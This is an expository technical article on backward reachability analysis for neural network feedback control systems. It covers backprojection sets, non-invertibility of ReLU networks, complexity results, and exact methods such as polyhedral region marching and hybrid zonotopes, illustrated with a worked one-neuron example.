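# Backward Reachability and Backprojection Sets for Neural Network Control Systems

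## What does it mean to check a neural controller backward from the unsafe states?

Backward reachability analysis is a way to prove that a controlled machine will stay out of danger. It starts from the states the machine must never enter, such as the positions in which a drone would overlap a building, and finds the earlier states that lead there. A machine that starts outside all of those earlier states cannot reach the dangerous ones within the time the analysis covers. Forward reachability analysis instead starts from the states in which the machine may begin and finds every state it could reach.

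Control engineers have used both kinds of analysis for decades on machines with conventional controllers, but neural networks have made the job harder. Networks now steer legged robots over rough ground and bring quadrotors out of aggressive manoeuvres, but standard training methods don't guarantee their safety. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) set out to fill this gap in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*.

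Engineers in industry usually check a controller by simulation, running the system from many starting points and looking for failures. Simulation scales well, as *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) notes, but it cannot provide a formal guarantee, because the system may fail from a starting point between those sampled. Reachability analysis handles whole sets of states at once, so its proof covers every state in the set, but its computing time rises steeply with the number of state variables.

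### The closed loop

A neural feedback loop has two parts. The plant is the system under control, and the network reads the plant's state and chooses the control input. Time moves in steps. At step t the state x(t) is a list of numbers, for instance a vehicle's position and speed, and the loop obeys

x(t+1) = p(x(t), u(t)), with u(t) = π(x(t)).

Here p is the plant's dynamics and π is the network. Substituting the second equation into the first gives a single function, f(x) = p(x, π(x)), which maps each state to the next.

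The model also restricts the control input to a set U of admissible values, such as the thrust a motor can deliver, and the state to an operating region X. The restriction on the state matters more when working backward than forward, because an obstacle's location does not limit how fast a vehicle might have approached it. Without X, the computation would include vehicles that start implausibly far away and move at unrealistic speeds. Rober and colleagues therefore assume that the analyst supplies an X containing every possible earlier state.

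Real control loops also have sensor noise and disturbances such as wind. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) includes both in its forward analysis but omits them from its backward analysis. Without them, each state has exactly one successor, which keeps the definitions short.

A safety question also needs an initial set X₀ of possible starting states, an unsafe set A, and a horizon T, the number of steps the proof must cover. A backward computation starts from a set called the target set. For a safety check the target is A, but an analyst who wants to know which states lead to a goal can use the goal instead.

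Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and applies an activation function to each result. The most common activation function in this field is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network therefore applies different linear formulas in different regions of its input space, and the formula changes only where some neuron switches between these two cases.

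A plant with one state variable and a network with one neuron are enough to show how the sets behave:

x⁺ = 1.5x + u, with u = −max(0, x).

The symbol x⁺ means the state one step later. Let x be a vehicle's position on a line, with an obstacle occupying the interval A = [−1, 1]. The states lie in X = [−8, 8] and the controls in U = [−8, 0]. With no control, the plant multiplies the position by 1.5 at every step, so the vehicle drifts away from zero on either side.

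For negative x, the neuron outputs zero and the next position is 1.5x. For x at or above zero, the control is −x and the next position is 0.5x. The controller therefore lets a vehicle on the left drift away from the obstacle and pulls a vehicle on the right into it. The controller is impractical, but we can work out all of its sets by hand.

### Two routes to a safety proof

The forward route follows the initial set through the loop. Everett and colleagues define the forward reachable sets by a recursion:

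F₀ = X₀, and Fₜ₊₁ = the set of all f(x) with x in Fₜ.

Fₜ contains every state the system can occupy after t steps. The system is safe up to the horizon if none of the sets F₀, F₁, …, F_T intersects A.

The backward route follows the unsafe set against the direction of time. Its sets are the backprojection sets:

P₀ = A, and Pₜ₊₁ = the set of all x in X for which f(x) lies in Pₜ.

Pₜ is the set of states from which the network drives the system into the unsafe set A in exactly t steps. The system is safe up to the horizon T if the initial set does not intersect any of P₀, P₁, …, P_T. Akinwande and colleagues state both criteria in this step-by-step form, and either one is enough to prove safety.

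In the one-neuron example, a state x below zero moves to 1.5x, so it enters A when 1.5x ≥ −1, or x ≥ −2/3. A state at or above zero moves to 0.5x and enters A when x ≤ 2. The first backprojection set is therefore [−2/3, 2]. Each further step backward multiplies the left end by 2/3 and the right end by 2.

Suppose the vehicle starts somewhere in [5, 6]. The table shows the forward sets from that interval next to the backprojection sets of the obstacle.

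| Steps t | Forward reachable set from [5, 6] | Backprojection set of [−1, 1] | Safe at this step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [5, 6] | [−1, 1] | yes |
| 1 | [2.5, 3] | [−2/3, 2] | yes |
| 2 | [1.25, 1.5] | [−4/9, 4] | yes |
| 3 | [0.625, 0.75] | [−8/27, 8] | no |

For two steps, the forward sets stay clear of [−1, 1] and the backprojection sets stay clear of [5, 6]. At the third step, both tests fail. A vehicle that starts at 5 passes through 2.5 and 1.25 and arrives at 0.625, inside the obstacle. A safety proof with a two-step horizon is valid here, but it doesn't cover the crash at the third step. Akinwande and colleagues tested their full strategy on benchmarks with longer horizons, including 20 steps for a cart and 50 for a simplified car.

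The criterion has to cover every step because backprojection sets need not contain one another. A vehicle at −0.9 is inside the obstacle at step 0, but its next position is −1.35, which is outside, and it then drifts further left. It belongs to P₀ but to none of the later sets, so checking only P₃ would wrongly classify it as safe. At the fourth step, the recursion puts the right end at 16, and the operating region X cuts it back to 8.

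When the sets are exact, forward and backward analysis always lead to the same conclusion about safety, so the choice between them depends on other factors. A starting state x₀ lies in Pₜ exactly when t applications of f carry it into A, in which case Fₜ contains a point of A.

One advantage of working backward is that the result can be reused for different initial sets. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes forward sets as mainly useful for checking a system from a specific worst-case initial set, and backward sets as a general map of the states from which safety holds. In the table above, the forward column applies only to the initial set [5, 6]. The backward column shows that every start in (4, 8] is safe for two steps, that no start between 0 and 8 is safe for three, and that every start below −1 is safe indefinitely, because the vehicle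 only drifts further left. Everett and colleagues therefore base the choice between forward and backward analysis on which set, initial or target, the analyst knows in advance and which changes often.

Forward and backward analysis also produce different errors, since computers can seldom find either kind of set exactly for a network of realistic size. Rober and colleagues give the example of a ground robot whose network steers it above an obstacle from some starting points and below it from others. A single convex shape drawn around both bundles of paths also covers the obstacle between them, so the forward proof fails although every path is safe. The backprojection sets stay close to the obstacle and never reach the starting points, so the backward proof succeeds.

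Backward analysis can also finish early. If P₁ lies entirely inside A, then P₂ lies inside P₁, P₃ lies inside P₂, and so on, so computing P₁ is enough for every time horizon. Rober and colleagues found this with a six-variable quadrotor model and could stop after the first set.

### The network's control and any control

The recursion for Pₜ contains the network, which is the difficult part. Leaving the network out gives a larger and simpler set. The backreachable set of a target contains every state from which some admissible control, not necessarily the one that the network would choose, leads into the target in one step:

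B₁ = the set of all x in X for which some u in U puts p(x, u) in A.

In the example, the backreachable set contains every position x for which −1 ≤ 1.5x + u ≤ 1 for some u between −8 and 0. The strongest push, u = −8, brings the vehicle into [−1, 1] from as far right as x = 6, because 1.5 × 6 − 8 = 1. With no push, the furthest start on the left is x = −2/3. The backreachable set is therefore [−2/3, 6], while the network's own one-step set is [−2/3, 2].

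The gap between 2 and 6 matters because the whole initial set [5, 6] lies inside the backreachable set. An analysis based only on the control limits would therefore report a possible crash at the first step, whereas a crash under the actual controller takes three steps. Everett and colleagues recommend backreachable sets when the controller is a black box or does not exist yet. They are also useful with a trained network. The backreachable set always contains the network's set and can be computed without propagating anything backward through the network, so the search for the smaller set can be limited to the backreachable set.

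That search needs shapes a computer can store. A hyper-rectangle, or box, gives every state variable a lower and an upper limit. A polytope is a bounded region defined by a finite list of linear inequalities, so its faces are flat but can slope. Boxes take little computation but fit slanted sets badly. When Everett and colleagues gave their forward sets more faces, the sets became tighter and the computing time rose in proportion.

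The computations rely mainly on two kinds of optimisation problem. A linear program (LP) minimises or maximises a linear function under linear constraints, and solvers handle even large ones quickly. Putting a box around a set takes two LPs for each state variable, one for its smallest value and one for its largest. The example has one state variable, so boxing its backreachable set takes two LPs, which minimise and maximise x subject to the inequalities on 1.5x + u, on u and on x. The minimum is −2/3 and the maximum is 6.

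The network's own set cannot be written as an LP, because the constraint u = −max(0, x) has a kink at zero. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) restricts some variables to whole numbers, and a variable restricted to 0 or 1 can record which side of its kink a neuron is on. The one-neuron network needs one such variable. The value 0 covers the states from −2/3 to 0 and the value 1 covers the states from 0 to 2, which together give the exact set. The encoding is also exact for large ReLU networks, but the number of combinations can double with each neuron, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially.

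For linear plants, Rober and colleagues replace the network with linear upper and lower bounds and solve linear programs (LPs). For nonlinear plants, they represent a ReLU network exactly and solve mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs).

Replacing the network with bounds gives an approximate set instead of the exact one. An over-approximation is guaranteed to contain the true set, and analysts use it to show that a system avoids an obstacle. An under-approximation is guaranteed to lie inside the true set, and analysts use it to show that a system reaches a goal. The backreachable set [−2/3, 6] is also an over-approximation of the network's set [−2/3, 2], though a crude one.

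### One name for several sets

The literature uses these terms inconsistently, especially "backward reachable set". Everett and colleagues use it for the states from which some admissible control leads to the target, and reserve "backprojection set" for the states from which the network's own control does. Rober and colleagues keep the second term and shorten the first to "backreachable set". Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge this distinction but use "backward reachable set" for the states that the network's control takes to the target. Their method needs no bounds on the control input, so they see no need for two terms. "Backward reachable set" therefore refers to [−2/3, 6] in Everett and colleagues' usage and [−2/3, 2] in Akinwande and colleagues' usage.

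A third meaning comes from work on networks alone. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) defines the backward reachable set as all the inputs that a network maps into a chosen output region. This definition includes no plant or time step. In one test, however, the network represents an entire closed loop, a linearised model of a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, so its inputs are states and the set is a backprojection set.

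Outside the neural network literature, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023) draws another distinction. It studies plants in which a control input and a disturbance have opposing effects. Depending on how the two interact, the backward reachable set contains either the states that a controller can steer into the target, which helps in designing a controller, or the states that cannot avoid the target, which helps in checking safety. The two sets are the same in the one-neuron example because the network fixes the control and there is no disturbance.

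Whether a safety analysis is correct can depend on which reachability construction it uses. *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* (Mitchell, 2006) examines eight forward and backward constructions for systems with a free input. Some compute sets, which describe a single moment, and others compute tubes, which cover the whole horizon. If the input is chosen to make the system unsafe, forward and backward sets and tubes can all be used to check safety. If the input is chosen to keep the system safe, only the backward reachable tube always gives the right answer, because it includes the states from which the system enters the unsafe states at any time within the horizon, not only at its end.

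## Why can a neural network not simply be run in reverse?

A plant without a network is often easy to reverse. With the control switched off, the vehicle in the running example moves by x⁺ = 1.5x. Dividing by 1.5 gives its earlier position, so the positions that lead to the obstacle [−1, 1] in one step are [−2/3, 2/3]. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) notes that forward and backward analysis differ only by a change of variables for systems without networks.

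Reversing a network means finding the preimage of a set of outputs, which is every input that the network maps into that set. For a typical controller, the preimage is unbounded and comes in several pieces. A layer with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show why.

### What a single layer erases

Take the layer

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

| Output (h₁, h₂) | Conditions on the input | Inputs that produce it |
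|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | x₁ + x₂ = 3 and x₁ − x₂ = 1 | the single point (2, 1) |
| (3, 0) | x₁ + x₂ = 3 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | a ray from (1.5, 1.5) through (0, 3) and on without end |
| (0, 0) | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | a wedge covering a quarter of the plane |

A ReLU sends every non-positive number to zero, so a neuron with a positive output gives an equation its inputs must satisfy, while one with output zero gives only an inequality. *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) accordingly describes the preimage of one output as a flat subspace cut by linear inequalities. The preimage is larger when more outputs are zero, and *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (2023) proves the general form of this pattern. In the running example, every position at or below zero produces the control u = 0, so a backward pass from that control would return an infinitely long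 interval.

The leaky ReLU removes this obstacle by multiplying negative numbers by a small constant, say 0.1, instead of replacing them with zero, so an output of −0.2 can only come from −2. But the weights can still erase information. If the second neuron of the layer is changed to h₂ = max(0, −x₁ − x₂), both neurons depend only on the sum x₁ + x₂, and the weight matrix is singular. The output (3, 0) then comes from every point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 3, and with a leaky ReLU all of those points would still share one output.

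Controllers also have fewer outputs than inputs. Rober and colleagues verified a quadrotor model with six state variables, controlled by a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and three outputs, one for each control input. Reversing the output layer alone means solving three equations in 20 unknowns, which leaves at least 17 of them free.

A hidden layer can avoid losing information if it is wide enough. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) uses a known criterion: a layer gives different outputs for different inputs exactly when the weights of the active neurons have full rank in every region of the input space. The wedge in the table fails this test because no neuron is active there. Apart from the constants a layer adds, the inputs x and −x activate opposite neurons, so a layer that passes needs at least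 twice as many neurons as inputs. Deciding whether a layer passes is computationally hard in the worst case, although the time depends mainly on the number of inputs. A controller with six inputs and three outputs still loses information at its output layer, however wide its hidden layers are.

### How one set becomes several

If we add an output y = h₁ + h₂ to the original layer, the inputs with y between 1 and 2 form a bent band made of three polyhedra, one for each combination of active neurons that can produce a positive output. The points (−2, 3) and (−2, −3) both give y = 1, but their midpoint (−2, 0) gives y = 0, so the preimage is not convex even though the target interval is.

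With the altered layer, y is the absolute value of x₁ + x₂, so the preimage consists of two separate parallel strips, one where the sum lies between 1 and 2 and another where it lies between −2 and −1. Any convex set that contains both strips also contains the line between them where y is zero.

In a deeper network, each piece can split again at every layer on the way back to the input. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) explains that for a network built from piecewise-linear functions such as the ReLU, the preimage of a polytope, or even of a single point, is a union of polyhedra that may be unbounded. *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2022) gives a method for finding the whole union, but its running time grows exponentially, which rules out large networks.

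### The state enters the next state twice

Even a perfect inverse of the network would not give the backprojection set. In the running example, the next position is 1.5x + π(x), so the current position x affects the next one both directly and through the network. Inverting the network requires a set of controls, but the target is a set of next positions, and whether a control leads into the obstacle depends on the vehicle's current position.

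Under the control u = −2, the plant moves the vehicle into [−1, 1] from any position between 2/3 and 2, but the network outputs u = −2 only at x = 2, so only that position meets both conditions. Under u = −3, the vehicle must start between 4/3 and 8/3 to reach [−1, 1], but the network outputs u = −3 only at x = 3, so no position qualifies. Under u = 0, the vehicle must start in [−2/3, 2/3], and the network outputs u = 0 whenever x ≤ 0, so the overlap is [−2/3, 0]. The backprojection set [−2/3, 2] is the union of these overlaps over every possible control. Inverting the network over all admissible controls at once gives no information, because every position in the operating region X = [−8, 8] produces an admissible control.

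If the plant is linear, an analyst can absorb it into the network. Any number x equals max(0, x) − max(0, −x), so a pair of ReLU neurons can carry the state forward unchanged, a replacement that Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use in their proofs. The whole loop then becomes one network with as many outputs as inputs:

x⁺ = 0.5 max(0, x) − 1.5 max(0, −x).

This loop can be run in reverse because x⁺ always increases with x. If the controller is doubled to u = −2 max(0, x), the loop can no longer be reversed. Positive positions now move to −0.5x, so the target [−1, −0.5] has two separate sets of predecessors, [−2/3, −1/3] and [1, 2].

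### How hard is the exact question?

An analyst may not need the whole preimage, only to know whether a given region of inputs contains a point whose output meets some linear conditions. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The analyst can quickly check a proposed point by running the network on it. But no known algorithm finds such a point, or rules one out, in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

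The question is a special case of exact backward analysis. If the plant copies the control into the next state, the question is whether the one-step backprojection set intersects the initial set. It is also a special case of exact forward analysis, so the result gives no reason to prefer either direction.

The proof turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. The problem is to decide whether true-or-false statements can be assigned values that make every clause in a list true, where each clause joins three statements with "or". Each statement becomes an input equal to 0 or 1. Each clause becomes the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which equals 1 if any of its three inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The sum of these expressions reaches the number of clauses only if the problem has a solution.

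Network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the proof also needs a device that excludes the values in between. Sälzer and Lange found that the device in the original proof does not work. With its tolerance set to 0.1, for example, it accepts an input of 0.5. They replaced it with a pair of neurons that compute the input's distance from 1/2, which equals 1/2 within the allowed range only at 0 and 1. The theorem still holds with this change, and they also showed that the problem remains hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

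NP-completeness describes how the worst case grows with network size, so it does not show that any particular controller is hard to check. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. The limit bounds the number of combinations of active and inactive neurons, and each combination leaves a linear program. That number can still be enormous, and for the quadrotor network's 40 neurons it is 2⁴⁰, about a trillion.

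Most of those combinations never occur when the state has few variables. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, cite a bound on the number of regions in which a network is linear. For a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each, the bound is n^(Ld), up to a constant factor. With two hidden layers of 20 neurons and two state variables, this gives 20⁴, or 160,000. With six state variables it gives 20¹², about four thousand trillion, which is no help because it exceeds the number of combinations. They also proved that, under a standard conjecture about 3-SAT, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case than checking the regions one by one. Exact analysis is therefore realistic for shallow controllers with few state variables, and the number of variables matters more than the number of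 neurons.

Individual networks can also be much easier to analyze than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on 45 networks from an early prototype of an aircraft collision avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU neurons. They proved several properties, including that the network always outputs "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Splitting every neuron into its active and inactive cases would have produced up to 2³⁰⁰ subproblems, but the solver could leave many neurons unsplit. These checks covered only the networks, with no plant in the loop.

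### Networks designed to be invertible

Another response is to build or train networks that have an inverse. *Analyzing Inverse Problems with Invertible Neural Networks* (Ardizzone, Kruse and colleagues, 2018) adds extra outputs, called latent variables, that hold the information an ordinary network would lose. *VINA* (2026) still defines invertible networks this way, as a continuous map with a continuous inverse whose outputs are split into the wanted quantities and the latent ones. A controller with six states and three controls would need three latent outputs. Running it backward from given control values would also require values for the three latent outputs. The analyst doesn't know these, so the answer is again a set of states, one for each possible choice of latent values.

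*Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) instead constrains the training. Each block computes x + g(x), and the training keeps the Lipschitz constant of g, the largest factor by which g can stretch the distance between two inputs, below 1. Every output y then comes from exactly one input x. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) describes how to find x by starting with x = y and repeatedly replacing x with y − g(x). With g(x) = 0.5 max(0, x) and y = 3, the successive values 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and so on converge to the correct input, 2.

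The same theorem explains the behaviour of the running example. The loop is 1.5 × (x + π(x)/1.5), and π(x)/1.5 has a Lipschitz constant of 2/3, so the loop has an inverse. Doubling the controller raises the constant to 4/3, so the theorem no longer guarantees an inverse, and the predecessors split into two intervals. A controller with a small enough Lipschitz constant can therefore give an invertible loop on an invertible linear plant without any special architecture. Even then, the iteration finds only one earlier state for one later state, while a safety proof needs all the predecessors of a set.

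These methods have limitations. A block of the form x + g(x) must have as many outputs as inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that holding a whole network's Lipschitz constant to 1 limits the functions it can represent. The training method also estimates how far each weight matrix can stretch its inputs, but this estimate can fall below the true value and never exceeds it. A formal proof that relies on invertibility would therefore need a separate upper bound.

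Rober and colleagues use neither approach because either would severely restrict the systems they could analyse. Their method for linear plants accepts any network for which existing tools can compute linear bounds, and their method for nonlinear plants accepts any network with piecewise-linear activation functions. This generality matters because an analyst usually receives a controller that someone else has already trained, and retraining it to be invertible would produce a different controller.

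### Searching forward over a bounded region

Most methods avoid inverting the network. They choose a bounded region that must contain the backprojection set, describe the network's forward behaviour over that region, and keep the states whose successor lies in the target. The state is an unknown in a system of constraints, and the solver looks for values that satisfy all of them.

In the running example the region can be the backreachable set [−2/3, 6]. The constraints are

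−2/3 ≤ x ≤ 6, u = −max(0, x), −1 ≤ 1.5x + u ≤ 1.

The state x = 5 gives u = −5 and a next position of 2.5, which is outside the target set. The state x = 1.8 gives u = −1.8 and a next position of 0.9, which is inside it. The states that satisfy every constraint form the interval [−2/3, 2], which is the exact backprojection set.

The backreachable set contains every state that the network sends into the target, so the search cannot miss a dangerous state as long as the network's controls stay within the limits U. If the network could output a control outside U, a dangerous state might lie outside the set, and the proof would fail.

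Working forward avoids the obstacles to inversion. Infinitely many positions still produce the control u = 0, but only those in [−2/3, 0] lie inside the region. A singular weight matrix is not a problem because the solver never inverts it. The state x is an input to both the plant and the network, so both appear as constraints on the same x.

The region must also be bounded because the MILP encoding of a ReLU uses constants that bound the neuron's input. Sälzer and Lange note that suitable constants are guaranteed to exist only if every input to the network is bounded.

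An analyst who studies a network alone can choose the input region. In *PREMAP* (2024), for example, a small network assigns each point of a square to one of four parking lots, and the method approximates the points assigned to the first lot with polytopes that do not overlap. The result covers only that square. In a safety proof, however, the region must contain every state from which the control loop could enter the unsafe set.

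The NP-completeness result still applies to an exact forward description of the network. If linear bounds replace the network, some states pass the test even though the real network would steer the system from them away from the target.

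## When can the backprojection set be computed exactly?

An analyst can avoid such false entries by keeping every linear piece of the network instead of bounding the network. When the plant is linear and the controller is a ReLU network, the exact backprojection set is a finite union of polytopes. A short formula gives each polytope, but there can be a great many of them.

### One polytope for each activation region

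Write the plant as x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c, where A and B are matrices and c is a constant vector. An activation region is a polyhedron of states on which no neuron changes between active and inactive. On region i the network reduces to a single formula, u = Kᵢx + kᵢ, so the loop becomes

x⁺ = (A + BKᵢ)x + Bkᵢ + c.

Suppose the target consists of every state y with Hy ≤ h. A state x in region i then reaches the target in one step exactly when

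H(A + BKᵢ)x ≤ h − H(Bkᵢ + c).

These inequalities are linear in x, as are those that define the activation region. Within the bounded operating region X, they describe a polytope, which may be empty. The backprojection set is the union of these polytopes over all activation regions.

The running example has A = 1.5, B = 1 and c = 0, and its single neuron divides the real line at zero. The formula gives [−2/3, 0] for x ≤ 0, where the closed loop is x⁺ = 1.5x, and [0, 2] for x ≥ 0, where it is x⁺ = 0.5x. Their union is the known set P₁ = [−2/3, 2].

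For the second step the target is P₁, which now consists of two pieces, and each region has to meet each piece.

| Region | Piece of P₁ | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | [−2/3, 0] | −2/3 ≤ 1.5x ≤ 0 | [−4/9, 0] |
| x ≤ 0 | [0, 2] | 0 ≤ 1.5x ≤ 2 | the point 0 |
| x ≥ 0 | [−2/3, 0] | −2/3 ≤ 0.5x ≤ 0 | the point 0 |
| x ≥ 0 | [0, 2] | 0 ≤ 0.5x ≤ 2 | [0, 4] |

The union is P₂ = [−4/9, 4]. With R regions and T steps, there can be up to R^T combinations, although here half of them shrink to a single point. Merging the two touching pieces of P₁ into [−2/3, 2] first leaves only two combinations to check.

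### Walking from region to region

With one neuron the regions are obvious, but a larger network needs an algorithm to find them. In *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, Vincent and Schwager (2020) cite an estimate of about Nⁿ regions for a network with N neurons and n inputs. Their algorithm visits only the combinations of active and inactive neurons that occur.

The algorithm runs the network on an arbitrary input and records which neurons are active. With that pattern fixed, the signal entering each neuron in every layer is a linear function of the network's input. Each neuron therefore contributes one inequality, and together the inequalities define the region around the chosen input where the pattern holds.

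Most of these inequalities are redundant because others imply them. To test one, the algorithm removes it and solves an LP that maximizes its left-hand side subject to the remaining inequalities. If the maximum does not exceed the right-hand side, the inequality is redundant. A faster check with a bounding box finds about 90% of the redundant inequalities without these LPs.

Each remaining inequality defines a face of the region, with another region on the other side. To cross a face, the algorithm switches the neuron whose inequality defines it, which can also affect neurons in later layers. Vincent and Schwager proved that the only neurons that can change state are those whose boundary coincides with the face and those whose inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0 in the current region. The algorithm repeats this for every new region and eventually reaches all of them, because they are connected through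 shared faces.

In each region, the algorithm adds the target's inequalities, as in the formula above, and stores the resulting polytope. On a single region, working backward is easier than working forward because the backward step never inverts a matrix. The forward image is easy to write down only if the region's matrix has an inverse. Otherwise it requires a projection, which takes more computation.

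To handle several time steps, Vincent and Schwager connect copies of the network in series. Their 12-neuron pendulum model maps an angle and an angular speed to their values 0.1 seconds later. Fifty copies make a 600-neuron network with 2,781 regions over the starting states they studied. The forward computation took 87 seconds on a 2013 laptop. They also computed backward from a small set around the resting position and found that only starts with positive angles reach it after 50 steps. A real pendulum would be symmetric, so the exact set showed an error in the learned model.

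A region-by-region search can stop as soon as it finds a safety violation, whereas older exact methods go through the network layer by layer and have no answer until they finish. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) gives the worst case for these older methods, in which the number of polyhedra doubles with every neuron. Vincent and Schwager compared their region search with a faster layer-by-layer method on networks from ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance prototype that Katz and colleagues had analysed. The safety property was that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. On each of two networks that violated the property, the region search found a violation in 0.01 seconds, against 5 to 7 seconds for the layer-by-layer method. On two networks that satisfied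 it, the region search took 20 and 32 seconds, about twice as long as the layer-by-layer method. These tests again involved no plant.

### When the search can skip most regions

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022), a longer version of the earlier work, adds a shortcut for loops with a continuous inverse. The preimage of a connected set under such a loop is connected, so the search can start from one piece of the backprojection set and visit only the neighbours of pieces it has already found.

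The test for an inverse uses the matrix of every region. It computes the determinant of the top-left entry, then of the top-left 2 × 2 block, and so on up to the whole matrix. If the determinant of each size is nonzero and has the same sign in every region, the loop has a continuous inverse. With one state variable, this means the slope must be nonzero and have the same sign in every region. The running example has slopes 1.5 and 0.5, so it passes. With the doubled controller the slopes are 1.5 and −0.5, so it fails.

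One experiment applied the shortcut to a learned model of the van der Pol oscillator, a standard benchmark with two state variables. The target was a goal, a small set around a stable resting point, and the backward search looked for the states that settle there. The network has two hidden layers of 20 neurons and 248 regions, compared with the 1,600 given by the Nⁿ estimate. Ten copies in series have 33,946 regions. Because the network passed the test, the search had to visit only 2,735 of them, which cut the time from 16 minutes to one.

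Their largest example is an aircraft that taxis along a runway, steered by a network that reads camera images. The two state variables are the distance from the centreline and the heading error. Because no formula turns a state into an image, they used a network to predict the image from the state, and they trained another to model the aircraft's motion. The combined loop has 93,298 regions, which took 44 hours to list. They then worked backward one step at a time, merging polytopes after each step. After 51 steps, the sets that lead to the two stable resting points consisted of 13,805 polyhedra. These sets are exact for the learned loop, but the computation does not account for how a real camera and aircraft will differ from it.

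### One description for the whole union

Thousands of polytopes are awkward to store and intersect, but a single hybrid zonotope can represent their union. An ordinary zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope also has binary generators, whose coefficients must be exactly −1 or 1, and linear equations that link the coefficients. Each choice of the binary coefficients gives one polytope, so 20 binary generators can describe up to about a million polytopes.

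Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, showed how to write a ReLU network's graph, the set of all pairs of input and output, in this form without error. For the running example's neuron, with its input x between −8 and 8 and its output h, their formula becomes

x = 4 − 4a − 4b − 4s, h = 4 − 4b,

a + a′ + s = 1, b + b′ − s = 1.

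The coefficients a, a′, b and b′ lie between −1 and 1, and s is −1 or 1. If s = 1, the last equation forces b = 1, which gives the half of the ReLU where h is zero and x runs from −8 to 0. If s = −1, the other equation forces a = 1, which gives the half where x and h are equal and run from 0 to 8.

The backward step adds the target to the same description. Describing the obstacle [−1, 1] takes one more coefficient, t, between −1 and 1. The next position must lie in the obstacle, which gives one more equation, 1.5x − h = t. The equations now restrict x to [−2/3, 0] when s = 1 and to [0, 2] when s = −1. These are the two pieces found earlier, obtained this time without listing the regions. Zhang and colleagues give the general version in closed form, building the matrices of the new set directly from those of the plant, the network and the target.

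Writing down the set this way takes little computation. Each neuron adds one binary coefficient, four continuous ones and three equations per time step, so N neurons over T steps produce T × N binary coefficients. This number grows linearly with the number of neurons, whereas an earlier version of the encoding by two of the same authors grew exponentially. The hard part is checking whether the initial set intersects the backprojection set, which requires solving an MILP with all of those binary variables.

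Zhang and colleagues tested the method over five steps on a double integrator (a point with a position and a speed) and on a ground robot with four state variables. Both controllers have hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons, and the limits on the control add two neurons for each control input. The set at the fifth step has 85 binary coefficients for the double integrator and 95 for the robot.

| System | Writing down five sets | Solving the MILPs |
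|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, 2 state variables | 0.045 s | 0.64 s |
| Ground robot, 4 state variables | 0.012 s | 0.75 s |

On the double integrator they also ran two LP-based over-approximation algorithms by Rober, Everett and How, which took 1.23 and 11.7 seconds. Both reported a possible collision, while the exact sets proved the system safe. The implementations used different programming languages, so the timings are weak evidence of relative speed, but the false alarms show that looser sets can fail to verify a safe system.

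The hybrid zonotope paper describes its theorem as the first to give exact backward sets for a linear plant with a network controller, and it describes Vincent and Schwager's method as limited to networks in isolation. However, that method can also handle a linear plant if the analyst first absorbs the plant into the network. The advantage of the hybrid zonotope method is that it avoids enumerating the network's linear regions. It also extends to nonlinear plants if piecewise-linear bounds replace the plant's dynamics, but the resulting sets are no longer exact.

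### Controllers with memory

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, so its output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. The plant's state alone no longer determines what happens next, so the recursion from Pₜ to Pₜ₊₁ no longer works. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) instead build the set of all pairs of a starting state and the state t steps later, assuming that the hidden state starts at zero. The exact backward set consists of the starting states from the pairs whose second state is in the target.

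Their encoding also saves binary variables. A neuron needs one only if its input can be both positive and negative over the states under study, and one linear formula is enough for each of the others. In their example, the plant is two carts joined by springs and dampers, with four state variables. A recurrent network with 4 units models the plant, and another with 8 units controls it. With a small initial set at t = 1, only 3 neurons needed a binary variable at t = 2 and 9 at t = 5.

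When too many neurons need a binary variable, the analyst can cap how many the method encodes exactly. The method replaces each of the other ReLUs with the triangle that encloses its graph over the input range, which needs no binary variable. For an input between α < 0 and β > 0, the triangle has area −αβ/2, and the method keeps the neurons with the largest triangles exact. The resulting set always contains the true set, never grows when the cap rises, and becomes exact once the cap covers every neuron that needs a binary variable.

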